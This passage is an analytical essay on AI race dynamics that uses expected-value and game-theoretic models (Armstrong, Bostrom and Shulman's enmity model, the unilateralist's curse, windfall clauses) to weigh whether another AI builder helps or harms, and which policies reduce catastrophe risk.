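| Project | *a* | *b* | Value if *v* = 0 | Value if *v* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent group | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Own state | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Foreign state | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | −0.03 |

In this example, the helper's own state is better at alignment, perhaps because it can pay for more safety research, while the group is more likely to use its AI well. If a police state is as bad as extinction (*v* = 0), the state is the slightly better choice. If *v* is −0.5, the group is clearly better. They tie when 0.40 + 0.10*v* equals 0.42 + 0.28*v*, at a *v* of about −0.11. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore support different builders because they assign different values to *v*.

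At *v* = −0.5, the foreign project is worth slightly less than extinction. On that view, an AI that obeyed the foreign government would on average be worse than one that killed everyone, so better alignment research there would do harm.

The formula applies only to a project that gains a decisive strategic advantage. It leaves out other outcomes, such as a police state confined to one country or a lasting balance between several AIs.

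### When nobody knows who will win

Suppose *v* is 0, the helper's own state has a 60% chance of winning, and the foreign state has a 40% chance. The expected value is 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.18, or 0.324. The independent group then enters with a 30% chance of winning, which reduces both states' chances proportionally, to 42% for the helper's state and 28% for the foreign state. The expected value rises to 0.347.

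The gain depends on whom the group displaces. The expected value would be 0.390 if all 30 points came from the foreign state, but 0.318 if they all came from the helper's own state, in which case the group would do harm by entering. The second case could easily happen, because an independent group probably competes for researchers and chips mainly with other projects in its own country.

A third competitor may also make everyone hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that haste leaves researchers less time to study AI at each level of ability, and that fierce competition moves people from safety research to building more capable systems. If the group's entry lowered every *a* by more than about 6.6% (for the state, from 0.70 to about 0.65), the harm would outweigh the gain. Someone with a *v* of −0.5 could accept a fall of about 27%, because on that view the group is much better than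 the average of the other two.

Nobody can measure a 6.6% change in the chance of alignment in advance, but mathematical models of races give at least some idea of whether a change that small is realistic.

### Why dread of a rival makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

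Suppose all teams know that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly what the runner-up can expect to gain. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader succeeds safely multiplied by what that success is worth to the runner-up. Staying behind is at least as good when *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, so it chooses

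*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader chooses 0.75, and the risk falls to 25%. The teams' skills are the same in both cases, so the extra 45 percentage points of risk in the first case come entirely from greater fear of the other side's success.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity, but their derivation depends only on the runner-up's. The leader gives up safety because the runner-up might otherwise overtake it by taking fewer precautions. A leader that made its victory less frightening to the runner-up could therefore be more careful.

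The earlier example shows how enmity might arise if a team thinks it has a 0.8 probability of using an aligned AI well and its rival has a 0.3 probability. At *v* = 0, the team values the rival's aligned AI at 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of its own, so its enmity is about 0.63. At *v* = −0.5, its enmity is slightly above 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave that case out because such a team would prefer a disaster to the rival's success. The people who most fear a police state may therefore be the most willing to risk extinction to stop a rival from creating one.

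In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive the same formula as a special case of a more general model and also find that safety falls as enmity rises. They quote Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would not succeed in building one.

### The effect of a third team

Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety, but when μ is small, a team can easily win by cutting safety.

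If capabilities are public, the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1), so more teams usually means a closer race. As long as μ is no larger than *e*, average safety is μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)], and adding a third team lowers it by a quarter. With μ and *e* both at 1, the risk of disaster rises from 67% to 75%. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1. With the same values of μ and *e*, adding a third team then lowers safety by a third and raises the risk from 50% to 67%.

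Both reductions are far greater than the 6.6% that would be enough to make the group's entry harmful in the earlier example. With public capabilities, the reduction from a third team falls to 6.6% only when μ is about seven times *e*. For that to happen, skill would have to matter far more than cutting corners, or the teams would have to be nearly indifferent to who won.

Extra teams can make the race safer in one case, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take large risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

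These percentages follow from simple assumptions, such as equal enmity and capabilities that teams cannot change. They are no better than guesses about an actual race, but they shift the burden of proof to anyone who wants to start another project. That person should explain why the race is unusually insensitive to new competitors, since little in the model supports that assumption.

### Whether competitors should reveal their progress

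Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information often increases the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Two teams that know they are close have much more reason to gamble than a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead.

In the model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and find that public capabilities are then more dangerous than private ones only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise, openness helps because teams that are far behind stop trying so hard. Their example is the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States built missiles rapidly because its Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles,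 compared with its own 40.

Secrecy looks worse when competitors can respond to one another over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. If each firm sees the other's new models only after a delay, a firm that breaks a promise to slow down can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In some cases, mutual restraint is possible only if the delay is short enough.

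In the older model, teams choose their level of safety once and have no promises to enforce, so they mainly use information to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use information to punish cheating. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger once competitors have agreed on limits than in an unrestrained race.

### Whether danger makes competitors slow down

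*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that greater danger does not make competitors more careful in a race where the winner takes everything. A disaster hurts both sides equally whoever causes it, so a side that waits gets no protection from its rival's mistakes. The harm from a disaster is the same whether a side waits or goes ahead, so it cancels out of the comparison, however large it is.

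Fudenberg and Koh reach a less gloomy conclusion because the firms in their model can persuade each other to pause. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of it. When the risk is low, a firm gains by racing even if its rival would hold back. When the risk is high, a firm benefits from slowing at least briefly even if its rival never does, so an endless race cannot be stable. At intermediate risk, each firm does what it expects the other to do, and both racing and restraint can last. But if AI is already far ahead of safety knowledge, the leader may race forever because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

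A dangerous race can therefore slow down without a single controller, but only if the competitors recognise the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control, and that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

Competitors who are behind do not always gamble. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may enter a market too slowly because they want to learn from their rivals' experiments. Waiting makes much less sense for a state that expects the winner to control it permanently than for a company that expects to have customers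 next year.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a simplified version of such a race in pairs. They repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately but increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would take fewer risks when the limit was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind. The players risked only their own rewards, and people in a government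 or company may decide differently.

### What one more builder or one careful builder changes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each laboratory improves its chance of the prize by arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two competing laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. The chance of survival falls by nearly half when a third laboratory joins and by about a quarter when a fourth does.

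Those numbers are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example and adjusted the model so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. He also assumed that the number of laboratories would not affect the total danger if their speed stayed the same, so the increase comes entirely from their incentives to hurry. The increase is still much larger than the 6.6% the independent group could accept.

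A supporter might reply that the independent group would be more careful than the others. That care would make it safer if it won, but might also make it lose, and its rivals would have little reason to copy it. Gan finds that when one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, the others slow only part of the way, and total risk falls much less than it would under a rule that bound every laboratory.

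Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing an industry among more firms increases speed and risk. Beyond a certain market size, the firms race even though each can expect to lose from achieving AGI. But in some circumstances, a cautious public project can improve the outcome by entering the race. This slightly strengthens the case for a state project, but only if the project stays cautious when it falls behind.

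### Builders' opinions of themselves

The independent group supplied, or at least influenced, the estimated 0.8 probability that it would use its AI well, and people tend to overestimate their own goodness. In a 2000 study by the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, 83% of students predicted that they would buy a flower for charity, but they predicted that only 56% of their fellow students would. In fact 43% bought one, so their predictions about others were more accurate than their predictions about themselves.

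A similar error could reverse the decision about the group. At *v* = 0, a new project that displaces both states in proportion helps only if it is worth more than the existing average of 0.324. If *a* is 0.5, *b* must therefore be above about 0.65. If *b* is actually 0.6 instead of 0.8, the group does harm by entering, even if nobody else hurries.

Self-flattery also makes the race more dangerous. If both sides rate themselves at 0.8 and the other at 0.3, each has an enmity of about 0.63. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.3 would then run a 52% risk of disaster. If each side raised its estimate of the other to 0.6, their enmity would fall to 0.25 and the leader could be completely safe. Such suspicion spreads easily, even among people who all say they want to benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders feared a dictatorship by Hassabis and soon afterwards one by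 Musk.

A donor can partly correct for this by asking what *b* they would give to strangers with the same background, plans and legal controls. The donor can also ask a critic of the group for an estimate. The same discount should apply to officials who praise their own government, since they are also prone to self-flattery.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even groups with no bias in their own favour can cause harm if each decides alone, because the most mistaken group then decides for everyone. Suppose ten groups are considering a project that would make things worse, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one starts the project is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

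The curse matters a great deal to a donor the independent group has asked for money. Suppose five other donors have already refused. If a sensible donor would agree with probability 0.6 when the project is beneficial and 0.3 when it is harmful, five independent refusals lower the chance that it is beneficial from 50% to about 6%. The refusals are much weaker evidence if the other donors had no money to spare or all copied the first, so the donor should find out why they refused.

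Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for example by discussing the evidence and following the majority. This is good advice for groups with the same broad aims, but it works less well when an army and a foreign government are among the possible builders, because neither is likely to wait for the majority to agree. A majority can also be wrong, and if every group always deferred to it, a better new project might never start.

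The same problem can lead to unnecessary attacks. When several governments can each sabotage an AI project, the one that most overestimates the danger is the most likely to strike. Deterrence by sabotage therefore gives a lot of influence to the government with the worst information.

### Disagreement about how bad a police state would be

The choice between the group and the state changes at a *v* of −0.11, so a small disagreement about *v* can matter more than a large one about the probabilities. Part of the disagreement about *v* is factual. Suppose someone values a permanent police state at −0.2 but thinks a police state has a 20% chance of eventually giving way to a good future. Their *v* is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.2), or 0.04, so they should prefer the state. Someone who dislikes tyranny equally but expects AI to make it permanent might prefer the group.

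Someone unsure about *v* can use its probability-weighted average, because the formula is linear in *v*. If they think 0.1 and −0.5 are equally likely, the average is −0.2, and the group leads the state by 0.380 to 0.364.

Averaging the views of different people is much harder to justify. Suppose nine people put *v* at 0.1 and a tenth puts it at −10. Their average is −0.91, which favours the group, although nine of the ten prefer the state. A vote would ignore how strongly the tenth person feels, but an average would let anyone control the result by naming an extreme number. There is no mathematical way to decide which method is fair. The billions of people who would live with the result will probably not get to take part in either.

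### Measures that help whoever builds the AI

Someone who cannot identify the best builder may still be able to improve every likely builder. In the example, raising the state's *b* from 0.60 to about 0.65 would do as much good as the group's entry, leaving out the entry's effect on the race, and would not add a competitor. Forethought proposes safeguards against coups, such as joint approval of orders and outside audits, that are attempts to raise *b*. It leans tentatively against merging the Western projects, but it most favors measures that would be good whether there is one project or several.

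Raising *b* helps whenever *v* is below 1, because a good future is then better than a police state. Raising *a* helps only if *b* + (1 − *b*)*v* is positive, which requires a *v* above about −0.43 for the foreign state and above −1.5 for the helper's own state. Most people would probably accept that better alignment methods are good whoever uses them, but someone with a very low *v* has reason to want controls on rulers first.

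Lower enmity would make any leader safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model of Armstrong and colleagues to study promises, made before the race ends, to share extremely large profits from AI. If such a promise lowered enmity from 0.6 to 0.4, a leader with a lead of 0.3 could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 25%. But the runner-up would have to believe the promise, and a government that fears losing its independence may not care much about a share of the profits.

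Rules that bind all the builders can also work without anyone knowing who will win, though the builders may undo part of the benefit. In Gan's scenario, requiring each laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The reduction would be larger if the laboratories did not respond by racing faster. A common speed limit that delayed them by no more than 12 months would reduce the probability to 47%. The White House accord contains no such limit, and nothing in Gan's model suggests that the accord would slow the laboratories down.

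A person can also choose which kind of help to give. Suppose the independent group is already in the race with a 10% chance of winning. Money for faster computers might raise that chance to 20%, which would add about 0.008 to the expected value at *v* = 0. A race effect of just over 2% would cancel the gain. Or the person could help the group make its AI safer and raise its *a* from 0.5 to 0.6. This would also add 0.008, without giving anyone else a new reason to hurry. If the group published its safety methods, those methods might help even if another builder won.
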